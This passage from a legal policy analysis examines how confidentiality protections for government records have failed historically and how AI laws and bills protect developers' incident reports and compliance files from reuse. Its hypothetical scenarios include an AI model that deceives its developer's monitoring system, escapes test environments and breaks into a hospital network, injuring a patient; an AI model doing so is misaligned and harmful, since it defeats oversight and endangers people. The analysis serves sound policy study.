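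On April 7, 2025, the Treasury and Homeland Security departments agreed on a process for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to request taxpayers' addresses. They relied on an exception for non-tax criminal investigations. A request under this exception must give the person's name and address and explain why the information is relevant, and only officials working personally and directly on the investigation can receive it. Staying in the country after a final deportation order can be a crime, but deportation itself is a civil matter. The acting head of the IRS announced the same week as the agreement that she was leaving.

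In June ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS matched about 47,000 of them, less than 4%, and sent ICE the results in August.

Judges disagreed about whether this was legal. In May 2025, before the IRS had shared any data, Judge Dabney Friedrich in Washington refused to block the agreement because its terms followed the exception. In November, another judge in the same court, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the sharing after examining what the agencies had done. She found that the IRS had not made sure that ICE supplied proper addresses, or that the officials receiving the data were personally working on criminal investigations.

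In early February 2026 Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the records it had received from the IRS. An order against further disclosure would have come too late for the 47,000 people whose records ICE already had. The IRS then admitted it had sent some of the addresses by mistake.

On February 24 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Friedrich's decision, ruling that the exception covers requests that seek only an address. Two days later Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken the law roughly 42,700 times by sending ICE addresses without checking that ICE had supplied usable ones. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the appeals court was deciding what the exception allows, while Kollar-Kotelly was deciding whether the agencies had met its conditions.

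The conditions could have worked if the IRS had enforced them. An official reading one request can notice a missing address, but nobody can review 1.28 million requests in a single file that closely. A firewall that depends on case-by-case review also needs a limit on bulk requests.

### Singapore's contact tracing and Germany's truck tolls

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. Ministers said the government would use the data only to trace COVID-19 contacts. In January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could also get this data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand data relevant to an investigation. The police had already used that power in a murder case. The minister in charge of the program said he had not thought of the code when he gave his earlier assurance.

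Parliament passed a law within about a month. It limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offenses, and made other uses a crime. The law allowed less than the general police power did, but more than the original promise to use the data only for contact tracing.

Since 2005 trucks have paid tolls on German highways through a system that records where they travel. A law passed before the system began operating limited the data to toll collection, but in 2003 a local court in Gummersbach still allowed investigators to demand toll data about a stolen truck. In 2004 the German parliament made the ban on other uses more explicit by stating that nobody could transfer, use or seize the data under any other law.

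After a truck driver killed a parking lot attendant in late 2005, Interior Minister Wolfgang Schäuble called for police access to toll data. But a regional court in Magdeburg refused a request for the data in 2006, and parliament kept the ban on such access when it replaced the toll law in 2011. Between 2008 and 2013 a driver fired at hundreds of vehicles on German highways. Federal police could not search the toll records, so they installed their own license plate readers to find him. After his arrest, the head of the federal police again asked for access to toll data.

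The ban did harm, because a man kept shooting at other drivers while police built a substitute for records the government already had. Investigators eventually caught him without the toll data, but it is unclear how much sooner they would have caught him with it. Strict confidentiality can be harder to justify in a case like this than in an antitrust case, where investigators can usually demand the same facts from the company.

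### Where the protections failed

These few cases can't show how often firewalls fail, because they were chosen from those that historians, courts or legislators documented. Secret transfers may never become public, and refusals rarely lead to court cases and usually leave little record. Goldfield, for example, said he had also turned away the FBI and the Secret Service. The cases are more useful for showing how officials get around a promise.

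| Records | Promise | How officials tried to get them | Result | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census, 1942–47 | Statute limited use to statistics | New wartime statute | Names and business data released | Power lapsed in 1947 |
| Bureau of Mines, 1957–58 | Confidentiality box on a voluntary form | Exception in the Federal Reports Act | Justice Department read the files | General statistical confidentiality law in 2002 |
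| St. Regis, 1959–61 | Census statute and wording on the form | FTC order for the company's own copy | Supreme Court ordered the company to comply | Copies protected in 1962 |
| Energy statistics, around 1991 | EIA's view that its data was for statistics only | Legal opinion requiring disclosure | No documented transfer | Stronger pledge for some surveys after 2002 |
| US tax, 2025–26 | Statute with listed exceptions | Exception for criminal investigations | About 47,000 addresses shared | Conflicting court rulings |
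| TraceTogether, 2020–21 | Ministers' assurances | General police power | Used in a murder investigation | Limited to seven categories of crime |
| German truck tolls, from 2003 | Statute limited use to tolls | General power to seize evidence | Allowed by one court in 2003, refused by another in 2006 | Explicit ban on other uses in 2004 |

Only the wartime census disclosures depended on a new statute. In the other cases, officials relied on powers that already existed when the agency collected the records. Some used an exception in the confidentiality law, and others used a general investigative power that the promise of confidentiality had never excluded. A legislature can look for such powers in advance by listing everyone who can already demand the records and deciding whether each should keep that power.

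An unprotected copy caused the failure in only one case, but the same problem could easily arise under AI regulation because evaluators and cloud companies, as well as the developer, would hold copies of some records.

A plain violation is the hardest explanation to tell apart from the others. The IRS relied on a real exception but, according to Kollar-Kotelly, ignored the exception's conditions. Without the lawsuits, the public might have known about the agreement but not about the missing addresses. Commerce's early delivery of the war bond lists was a much smaller breach of procedure, and historians took decades to find it.

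A new statute was the rarest cause, but it did the most damage because it removed almost all the census protections at once. Careful drafting can't stop a later legislature from changing the law, but it can limit how many records are left to take, for example by requiring the agency to destroy those it no longer needs.

The people who held the records often tried to protect them. Austin opposed the FBI's bill, Ankeny argued with his superiors for more than a year, and EIA turned the Justice Department away. Each gained some time, but more senior officials or the government's lawyers overruled them. The German toll ban lasted longer because it expressly overrode other laws, so a judge could enforce it even when an interior minister wanted the data.

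## Legal rules that restrict reuse

Congress has written separate protections for particular kinds of records, such as survey answers, reports of cyberattacks and pilots' accounts of their own mistakes, but no single American statute protects compliance records in general. A legislature that wants to restrict the reuse of AI compliance records could borrow clauses from these protections, though most of them, as written, would not cover a license file.

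### Limits on purpose and disclosure

The strictest purpose limit is in the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), the 2002 law behind EIA's newer pledges to energy companies. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* requires an agency that collects data under such a pledge to use it "exclusively for statistical purposes". The agency can disclose a company's data for another purpose only if the company consents and the head of the agency approves. Contractors who work on the data face the same limits.

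A licensing authority couldn't simply put its files under CIPSEA, because the law treats a regulatory decision about a particular company, such as granting a license, as a nonstatistical purpose. But a statistical agency could run a separate survey on a question such as how often models escape their test environments. Officials would learn how common escapes are, but not which company to inspect.

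The U.S. Code also makes an exception to CIPSEA for false statements. A licensing law would need a similar exception. Otherwise a developer could lie in its application and then rely on the firewall to keep the evidence out of court.

Under CIPSEA, someone who has sworn to follow the law and willfully gives protected data to a person or agency not entitled to it faces a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison. The maximum prison term under the Trade Secrets Act is one year. CIPSEA's felony clause covers only disclosure, so an official who used the data within the agency to choose whom to investigate would break the purpose limit without committing that felony.

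Prosecutors do use penalties of this kind. In January 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, to five years in prison for giving news organizations the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. But because the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, criminal penalties are a better defense against a lone leaker than against an administration that shares records as a matter of policy.

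### Public requests, subpoenas and discovery

FOIA's third exemption lets an agency withhold information that another statute protects. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the FAA to rely on a statute that let its administrator withhold analyses of airlines' performance when he thought disclosure was not in the public interest. Congress then amended the exemption to require specific confidentiality language, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Major Supreme Court FOIA Cases*. The other statute must now leave the agency no choice about withholding, set particular criteria for it, or identify the type of material to be withheld. If Congress passed the statute after October 2009, it must also cite FOIA's third exemption by paragraph number. An AI law that merely called license files "confidential" would not meet these requirements, although parts of the files might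 still qualify for the exemption for business information.

A FOIA exemption applies only to public requests. Someone who sues the agency, or sues a developer and subpoenas the agency, can still ask a judge for the record. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered both a FOIA request and a discovery request for census address lists. The 1980 census had found that Essex County, New Jersey, and Denver were losing population. Local officials thought the Census Bureau had counted occupied homes as vacant, and they wanted the lists to check its count. Essex County sued under FOIA, while Denver sought the lists through discovery in its own lawsuit.

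A trial judge ordered the Bureau to remove the names and give the addresses to Denver employees, who would swear to keep them secret and use them only to correct the census. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requests. It held that the census statute met the conditions of FOIA's exemption and also created a privilege, which is a right to withhold evidence in a lawsuit even if the other side needs it to win. Denver stood to lose federal money and political representation, and the Court acknowledged that the city had important reasons for asking.

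The Court noted that most judges don't treat a FOIA exemption as an automatic privilege. In an earlier case it cited, a litigant could obtain exempt information if his need outweighed the government's need for confidentiality. Judges also read statutory privileges narrowly, which is partly why St. Regis lost its case over copies of its census forms. A firewall for AI records should therefore expressly bar anyone from obtaining them by subpoena or discovery, including the copies held by developers, evaluators and cloud companies.

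Such a privilege could hurt the victims of an accident. If the flaw-finding model shut down a hospital's network, the hospital might need the developer's incident report to prove negligence. The legislature could protect the report but leave the underlying server logs and emails available as evidence. The hospital would have to work harder to reconstruct what happened, but the developer couldn't hide a fact just by putting it in a report. Congress made a similar compromise for census forms in 1962.

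### A bar on regulatory use

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government and each other about cyberattacks and software flaws. *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using information that companies share with federal agencies under the act to regulate the companies' lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. Officials can still use the information to write cybersecurity rules and to prosecute certain crimes, such as espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

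If the developer of the flaw-finding model used the act to warn the government about a weakness the model had found in the developer's own systems, a regulator couldn't use the warning to restrict the developer's lawful business. But because the protection covers only lawful business, the regulator could claim that the developer's poor security was itself illegal.

Mandatory licensing would create a bigger gap in the act's protection. The act does not change what other laws require companies to report, and it lets officials use information they lawfully receive by another route, even if it duplicates a protected warning. If a license required the developer to report the same weakness, the act would not stop the regulator from using that report, so the licensing law would need its own restrictions on reuse.

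In early December 2026, the act was in force only under a stopgap extension that ends on December 11. It had expired on September 30, 2025, during a dispute over government funding, and lapsed again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress then renewed it until September 30, 2026, without changing its substance, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, has blocked a long renewal because he wants the act to restrict government pressure on social media companies.

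The lapses are weak evidence about how much companies rely on this kind of protection. In October 2025 Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* warned that companies might share less. A year later Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange information about attacks, said he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from taking part, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies probably expected Congress to renew the act, so their behavior during two short gaps doesn't show what they would do after a repeal.

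Congress also prepared for the act's expiry with a clause that continues to protect information companies shared while the act was in force. An AI law with an expiry date would need the same clause, or developers would worry that protection for their old incident reports would end on that date.

### A bar on enforcement use

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. Under its own rule, the FAA will not use a report "or information derived therefrom" in an enforcement action. The rule excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports about those to the authorities with the names attached.

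The FAA can still act on a mistake it discovers independently, for example from radar. Under a related policy, it generally won't fine the pilot or suspend her license if the mistake was inadvertent, she reported it within 10 days, and she had no other recent violation. This gives her a reason to report even if she thinks the FAA already knows.

An AI version could protect an engineer who reported that the flaw-finding model's filter had failed during testing. If the model had already damaged a real company's network, the accident exception would remove that protection, and the engineer might say as little as possible about the incident officials most needed to understand. But without the exception, a developer might avoid punishment for serious harm by reporting it promptly. A law could keep the exception for developers but protect engineers who made honest mistakes, which would encourage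 the people with the best information to report it.

Sending reports to an agency that can't punish anyone also makes the promise easier to keep. CAISI has no licensing power now, so it could receive confidential reports on near misses while a different authority decided on licenses. CAISI would then need a rule for urgent dangers, because the licensing authority might otherwise approve a model that CAISI knew was unsafe.

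### Critical infrastructure and copies sent elsewhere

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that companies volunteer about weaknesses in systems such as power grids and water supplies. The information is exempt from FOIA, and if a company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it "directly" in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Officials can generally use it only for the act's own purposes, with exceptions for criminal investigations and for Congress.

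A company claims this protection by attaching a standard notice to its submission. The notice would not protect a developer's license application, because the act excludes information that a company submits as a basis for a licensing or permitting decision. Congress wanted to encourage extra disclosures without letting companies hide what regulators already required. A developer could perhaps get protection for a separate, voluntary warning that its model had found a weakness in a water utility's software.

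Protection can also fail when a federal agency shares a record. If New York's AI office received a protected warning from a federal agency, a journalist might request it under New York's public records law. The cybersecurity act exempts shared information from state, tribal and local open-records laws and bars those governments from using it to regulate. The infrastructure act places similar restrictions on state and local recipients.

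Legal limits on reuse can't easily keep records from criminal defendants. The U.S. Code preserves disclosure in criminal prosecutions where another law requires it, and prosecutors generally have to give the defense any important evidence that might help it. If someone stood trial for using the flaw-finding model in an attack, a report suggesting that the model had acted on its own could be such evidence. A legislature could let the judge limit who sees the report, but couldn't fairly keep it from the defendant altogether.

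### Using a record as a lead

A firewall's wording determines whether it also stops derivative use, in which an investigator treats the record as a lead. American and European courts have provided two different models.

In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses refused to testify before a federal grand jury in California even though the government offered them immunity. The immunity statute barred prosecutors from using a witness's testimony, or anything "directly or indirectly derived" from it, against that witness in a criminal case. The witnesses wanted complete immunity from prosecution for the crimes they would discuss. The Supreme Court held that the narrower protection was enough because it left them in about the same position as if they had stayed silent. The government could prosecute one of them later only if it proved that all its evidence came from a source "wholly independent"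 of the testimony.

It can be very hard to prove that immunized testimony hasn't influenced the prosecution's evidence. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra scandal, gave immunized testimony to Congress in televised hearings in 1987. Prosecutors avoided the broadcasts and sealed the evidence they had already collected, but many of their witnesses had watched the testimony. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside North's convictions because the trial judge hadn't checked carefully enough whether the testimony had influenced the witnesses. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year.

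European competition law allowed more reuse. Several Spanish banks and their trade association had described their agreements to the European Commission in a clearance application and in answers to its questions. The Commission had to send copies of such filings to national authorities. When Spain's competition authority brought a case under Spanish law, the banks complained that it was relying on information they had given the Commission.

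In *Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española de Banca* (1992), the Court of Justice ruled that national authorities couldn't use as evidence the filings companies made when they notified the European Commission of an agreement. Companies took a risk by notifying, and in return they got immunity from the Commission's fines for what they did under the agreement afterwards. Using the filings to punish them under national law would have undermined that exchange. National authorities could still treat the information as "circumstantial evidence" when deciding whether to open a case, but they would then have to prove the facts with evidence obtained under national law.

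Applied to an incident report about the flaw-finding model, the two approaches would give different results:

| What the investigator does | If *Kastigar* applied | If the Spanish banks ruling applied |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the report to a court | Barred | Barred |
| Opens a case because of the report | Disputed, since American courts disagree about uses that produce no evidence | Allowed |
| Calls the engineer named in the report | The engineer's evidence is barred unless the investigator can prove an independent source | Doubtful, because officials can't rely on the report in a preliminary investigation |
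| Demands the developer's own logs | The logs are barred unless the investigator can prove an independent source | Allowed under ordinary powers once the case is open |

Neither ruling automatically protects an AI license file. *Kastigar* concerns testimony that the government compels from a person with a constitutional right to stay silent, and the court in the Spanish case interpreted a particular European regulation. A legislature that wanted to restrict reuse would have to write the restriction into the licensing law.

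Whether a rule bars agencies from using a report as a lead, and not only as evidence, could affect whether a developer reports a flaw. In the earlier example, faster approval was worth $10 million, reuse would cost $100 million, and other agencies accounted for 12 percentage points of the 20% chance of reuse. Suppose that 3 of those points came from use as evidence and 9 from use as a lead. Barring only use as evidence would reduce the total chance to 17%, so disclosure would still leave the developer $7 million worse off on average. Barring both uses would reduce it to 8%, and disclosure would leave the developer $2 million better off on average. These figures are invented, and if most agencies wanted the report itself as evidence, the narrower rule would work almost as well.

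A serious drawback of a complete bar on using reports as leads is that a developer could report every offense it could think of and then claim that any later investigation had started from its report. Investigators could guard against such claims by recording what they already knew, or by using a separate team that never saw the file, but this takes time and staff. A sensible compromise might bar leads for tax, immigration and minor regulatory cases but follow the Spanish banks ruling for serious crimes. Prosecutors could then investigate a deadly attack without using every incident report to start unrelated cases.

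Small differences in wording can decide how far a bar on reuse extends. The FAA's rule on aviation reports covers derived information, while the infrastructure act bars only direct use in civil lawsuits. A bill version of the cybersecurity act, kept by Cyber Policy Portal, would have applied its bar only where governments "directly used" information to regulate. The enacted text omits "directly", which helps a company argue that governments also can't use the information as a lead to other evidence. But Congress didn't mention derived information, so a court could disagree.

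### Personal data in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice has taken a stricter approach to personal communications data. Case C-162/22, decided in September 2023, concerned a Lithuanian prosecutor dismissed for allegedly passing information about an investigation to a suspect and the suspect's lawyer. Investigators had obtained data about his communications from telecommunications companies, and his employer then used the data in a disciplinary inquiry.

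The Court ruled that EU law forbids authorities to use such data, when companies kept and provided it to fight serious crime, to investigate corruption-related misconduct in office. Tracing someone's communications is a severe intrusion that only an important enough purpose can justify. An official who receives the data lawfully therefore can't transfer it to a less important inquiry, even if the misconduct is real.

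The ruling concerns data about people's communications and would not cover a developer's safety test. Its reasoning could still guide rules on the user conversations and identity-check records that a licensing authority might collect. A law could let the authority tell police about a customer planning a biological attack but forbid it to search the same records for evidence of unpaid taxes. Officials would need a list of permitted purposes because they are likely to consider their own purpose important.

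### Why the Fifth Amendment helps little

Companies can't rely on the Fifth Amendment in place of these statutes. It protects people from being compelled to be witnesses against themselves in criminal cases, but the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that companies have no such privilege. A developer therefore can't withhold an incident report from a grand jury on the ground that it incriminates the company.

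People have a privilege against self-incrimination, but it doesn't cover most records that the law requires them to keep. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), wartime price controls required a fruit wholesaler to keep records of his sales. He handed them over under subpoena and was convicted of making customers buy goods they didn't want to get the ones they did. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that the privilege doesn't protect records that a valid regulatory law requires. Most compliance records would fall under this rule.

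An employee who holds company records also can't use her own privilege to withhold them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury demanded the records of two companies from Randy Braswell, who ran them. He argued that handing them over would help incriminate him. The Court, again by five to four, decided that he was acting for the companies and had to produce the records. Prosecutors could not tell a jury that Braswell himself had produced them, but they could use what was in them.

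When an examiner asks an engineer to explain an incident, she can refuse to answer if her own words might incriminate her. The government can then compel her to answer only by granting immunity of the kind approved in *Kastigar*. But if the licensing law requires a written incident report, the developer has to file it, and another employee can write it from the logs, so the engineer's refusal withholds only what she alone knows.

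*Marchetti v. United States* (1968) is the main exception to the rule on required records. Federal law required professional gamblers to register and pay a special tax, and officials made the lists available to prosecutors in states where gambling was a crime. The Court ruled that James Marchetti could use the Fifth Amendment as a defense against punishment for not registering. Unlike the wholesaler's sales records, the registration was aimed at a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities", and it didn't involve records of a kind that gamblers normally kept.

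The government suggested that the Court save the gambling law by forbidding prosecutors to use the registrations. The Court declined because Congress had plainly wanted prosecutors to have them, and the restriction would have changed the law's purpose. An AI developer runs a lawful business and already keeps test results and logs, so courts would probably treat its license file like the wholesaler's records. Congress therefore can't rely on the Constitution to limit reuse and would have to write any limits into the statute.

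### Who can enforce the restrictions

Even a well-written restriction may do little if nobody can sue over a violation. The infrastructure act expressly creates no private right to sue. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Trade Secrets Act doesn't create one either, but that a company can use general administrative law to challenge an agency's decision to release its records. Such a challenge is useful only if the company learns of the decision in time. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn a company before releasing its confidential business information under FOIA, but it doesn't require a warning before one agency shares the information with another.

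Some laws provide damages for unlawful disclosure. A taxpayer, for example, can sue the government and recover at least $1,000 per violation, unless the disclosure resulted from a good-faith mistake about the law. If each of the roughly 42,700 violations that Judge Kollar-Kotelly found in the IRS case led to the minimum award, the government would owe about $42.7 million. But $1,000 would be far too little to compensate a company whose training methods had reached a competitor. A licensing law could instead let developers recover their proven losses and ask a judge to order the recipient to delete the record.

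A person may recover no damages under the Privacy Act even when an agency has violated it. Stanmore Cooper, a private pilot, hid his HIV infection from the FAA but disclosed it to the Social Security Administration to get disability benefits. Investigators found him by comparing the records of about 45,000 pilots in Northern California with benefit files. Cooper pleaded guilty to giving the FAA a false document, then sued over the sharing of his medical information. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't recover damages for mental or emotional distress, which was the only harm he claimed. An engineer whose records were shared unlawfully might also have no financial loss to claim, especially if she kept her job.

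Criminal defendants usually want to keep improperly obtained evidence out of their trial. Judges often exclude evidence that police obtained by violating the Constitution, but they are much less willing to do so when officials have broken a statute or an agency rule. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use a tax agent's recordings of conversations with a man suspected of bribing him, even though the agent had not gotten the approval that IRS rules required. Appeals courts have also refused to exclude evidence that officials obtained by violating the tax confidentiality statute.

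Congress can change this by writing the consequence of a breach into the law. The federal wiretap statute, passed in 1968, bars courts from admitting illegally intercepted phone calls and any evidence derived from them. A similar clause in an AI law would remove much of an investigator's reason to break the firewall. It could also free a guilty person because an official made a mistake, so a legislature might limit it to deliberate violations or to records that the developer had to provide.

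To exclude derived evidence, a court needs a way to trace it. If an access log showed that a prosecutor had opened an incident report on March 3 and called the engineer named in it on March 5, the defense would have a good reason to ask where the prosecutor got the name. Without the log, the developer might not suspect a connection. CIPSEA requires the Census Bureau and two other statistical agencies to keep a system that identifies who has accessed confidential data. An access log for compliance records should also record why each person opened a file. It should include searches across shared databases, because an investigator may see the important part of a report in the search results without opening it.

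A log is useful only if someone independent reads it. Under the cybersecurity act, inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies) must report to Congress every two years on whether officials used and shared the information appropriately, and how many times they used it to prosecute certain crimes. A report every two years may come too late for a developer whose model could be obsolete in six months, so the watchdog would also need to investigate individual complaints. Putting the burden of proof on the government, as *Kastigar* does, would also help, because a developer can't see the prosecutor's emails.

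### What a later legislature can change

None of these remedies works if the legislature decides to allow disclosure. In the census case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress could authorize disclosure whenever it chose. A European regulation that took effect in 2004 also narrowed the protection that the Spanish banks had won. It lets the Commission and national competition authorities exchange confidential information and use it as evidence, within limits on the purpose and subject of the case.

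A legislature can make an accidental repeal less likely by providing that later laws don't override the firewall unless they do so expressly. Congress put such a clause in the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies make decisions. A clause like this might stop a lawyer from reading a vague sentence about government efficiency as permission to share license files. It would not have stopped the wartime act of 1942, which expressly overrode other laws.

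## How well AI laws and bills protect compliance records

AI laws and bills so far put few limits on how compliance records can be reused, and a future Congress could weaken any limits that are enacted. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has detailed rules about who receives safety records but almost none about what the recipients may do with them. The laws in force in California and the European Union have similar gaps.

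### Three protections that are easy to confuse

According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act has a FOIA exemption, which keeps records from the public, but only part of a firewall, which would also keep other agencies from getting or using them. The Act also has a rule about which agency may halt a model, but that rule doesn't limit who can see or use the records.

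The bill's FOIA exemption covers the assessment reports and supporting materials that Commerce receives about very large developers. It doesn't cover incident reports, which developers file under a different section, so Commerce would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions to withhold them. The clause may also be misdrafted, because it cites FOIA as a whole, and since 2009 Congress has required such clauses to cite the specific paragraph containing FOIA's third exemption. A court might apply the clause anyway, because one Congress can't bind the next, but adding the paragraph number would avoid the dispute.

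The bill's partial firewall covers incident reports and developers' reports on catastrophic risk. It would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". The bill doesn't specify whose personnel or which needs qualify. A tax investigator could argue that she needs a report's information about the company's spending. A full firewall would require the need to relate to catastrophic risk and would forbid all other uses of the information.

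The halting rule limits who can restrict a model, so it doesn't affect an immigration officer who uses a safety report to deport an engineer. Its wording would still be a good template for a firewall, because other laws can't override the rule unless they expressly mention it, unauthorized orders are unenforceable, and the developer can sue. The bill gives nobody a comparable right when an official misuses a record.

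### Scoring the texts

In the table, "silent" means the text of the law or bill has no rule on the question. "Not established" means it may have one, but the available summaries don't describe one.

| Law or bill | Public disclosure | Sharing with other agencies | Use in unrelated enforcement | Derivative use | Copies held by evaluators and developers | Remedy for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
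| FRONTIER Act, July version | FOIA exemption for assessments but not incident reports | Need-to-know limit on incident reports; wide access for attorneys general | Silent | Silent | Five-year minimum storage; no shield against subpoenas | Silent |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Duty of confidentiality | Allows exchanges and warnings | No express bar | No express bar | Covers people who apply the Act, but not the developer's own copy | None in the article |
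| California SB 53 | Incident reports exempt from the state records law | Allowed after officials consider certain risks | No express bar | No express bar | Developer keeps redacted material for five years | None for misuse of a report |
| New York RAISE Act | Internal-use summaries exempt | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Illinois SB 315 | Rules on publishing audit results | Not established | Not established | Not established | Rules on keeping audit results | Not established |
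| Revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act, Anthropic's draft | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Article 78 is the AI Act's main confidentiality rule, and it covers the documents that developers of general-purpose models give to the authorities. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary. They must protect trade secrets and source code, and delete data when they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. FRONTIER sets minimum storage periods but no maximum. Article 78 doesn't stop officials from exchanging information or issuing warnings, and it doesn't change anyone's duty to provide information under national criminal law.

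California's law lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list omits the privacy of employees and users. A federal investigator can get a report if a California official agrees, and so has more access than a newspaper.

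Public accounts of the newest federal proposals mostly describe who could stop a model. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office doesn't mention limits on reusing records. The changes to FRONTIER that Lau and colleagues list don't include such limits either, though several would create more records.

### Who would hold FRONTIER's records

The bill would let the US Attorney General see a very large developer's unredacted assessment report and its supporting materials "upon request", from either the developer or its evaluator, without a subpoena or a stated purpose. The Attorney General runs the Justice Department, which includes the FBI and the federal antitrust prosecutors, so this clause would open the most sensitive file to officials with many other duties.

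State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports and assessments, so that they could enforce the act if federal officials didn't. But the bill's exemption applies only to the federal FOIA, so a journalist could request a report under the public records law of whichever participating state had the weakest exemptions. The regulations could require secure transmission to the states, but the bill doesn't override state records laws the way the 2015 cybersecurity act does for shared warnings.

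FRONTIER would probably produce more incident reports than the state laws do, because it covers stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the earlier June draft also dropped the state laws' requirement of actual harm. Officials would get earlier warning, but the reports would also create records about employees whose mistakes injured no one.

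FRONTIER also lacks some protections from that June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would have barred retaliation against AI whistleblowers and, as LawAI noted, renewed the 2015 cybersecurity act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the liability protections meant to encourage companies to share information. But the draft would also have let CAISI use audit reports to develop security guidelines, and directed it to work with intelligence agencies on some of its other guidelines. Such a broad purpose would make it hard to tell when someone was reusing a report.

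ARI complains that FRONTIER gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the act. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill's confidential channel for safety incidents does accept reports from the public. An employee could use it to report an incident, but not a violation such as a skipped audit. The bill also doesn't protect her from retaliation. If the Commerce Secretary relied on her report to issue an emergency order and the developer requested a hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer "all information" behind the order, with no exception for a source's identity.

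### One incident report and three requests

Suppose the flaw-finding model deceives its developer's monitoring system, breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down equipment, injuring a patient. The developer's incident report includes a user's conversations with the model and names the engineer who ran the monitoring, who has a temporary work visa. An immigration officer wants the engineer's details, an intelligence agency wants the conversations, and antitrust investigators want a passage about a deal with a competitor.

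Under FRONTIER, an immigration officer who wanted compliance records would ask the Commerce Department, which could refuse because the officer has no safety-related need to know. But the need-to-know clause is probably too vague to override the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally permits agencies to share information. The Privacy Act doesn't protect engineers on temporary visas.

The intelligence agency could more easily argue that it needs the report, because a foreign government might have directed the user. Commerce could then hand over private conversations without a warrant. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would already have much of the developer's file. MeriTalk reported that the bill requires developers to give the agency information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

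The antitrust investigators could get the report most easily, although their interest in it has the least to do with safety. A state attorney general who had opted in would already have the report, and many state attorneys general also enforce antitrust law. Federal antitrust prosecutors could get it through the Attorney General if the evaluator had kept it as supporting material. The Federal Trade Commission would have to ask the Commerce Department for it.

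**Under California's SB 53**, state officials could grant or refuse the immigration officer's request, because the law allows sharing with the federal government. They would have the same choice with the intelligence agency's request. The state's Attorney General enforces both SB 53 and California's antitrust law, and SB 53 doesn't forbid staff to use a safety report in an antitrust case.

**Under the EU's AI Act**, protection for compliance records depends more on other laws. European data-protection law generally limits new uses of personal data whatever the person's nationality, so an immigration authority would need a legal basis for obtaining the engineer's details. An intelligence service might get a warning about the user under Article 78, but the article doesn't give it a right to the full conversations. The service could also use its own country's law to seek them from the developer.

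The AI Office and the competition department are both part of the Commission, and Article 78 doesn't expressly stop one department from showing a report to another. If courts followed the Spanish banks ruling, officials could open a case because of the report but couldn't use it as evidence.

The engineer would be safest if the developer had left her name out of the report. FRONTIER itself lists only three items for an incident report: the date, why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary can add to that list by regulation, and could also tell developers to use job titles instead of names and to leave out conversations unless an investigator needs them to understand the incident.

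### Leaving less to reuse

A record that the government never collected, or has already destroyed, doesn't depend on an official keeping a promise.

#### Short retention

FRONTIER requires evaluators to prepare an assessment at least every six months. The developer and the evaluator must each keep the unredacted report and supporting materials for at least five years. After five years, an evaluator would hold at least ten reports on each developer, compared with about two under a one-year limit. Five years is also the general time limit for federal prosecutions, so the files would last about as long as prosecutors could use them.

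Deleting records early could make accidents harder to investigate. If a model caused an accident three years after its assessment, investigators would want to know what its developer had known. A law could require the agency to delete its copy after a year and the developer to keep the original for longer. That would protect the developer's employees from searches of a government database, but not from a subpoena to the developer.

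#### Inspection on the developer's premises

Examiners can also read the records at the developer's office and leave without copies. FRONTIER allows this for its annual compliance audits by letting developers restrict note-taking and copying. An agency that asked the auditor for its file would get only the report and any notes the developer had allowed.

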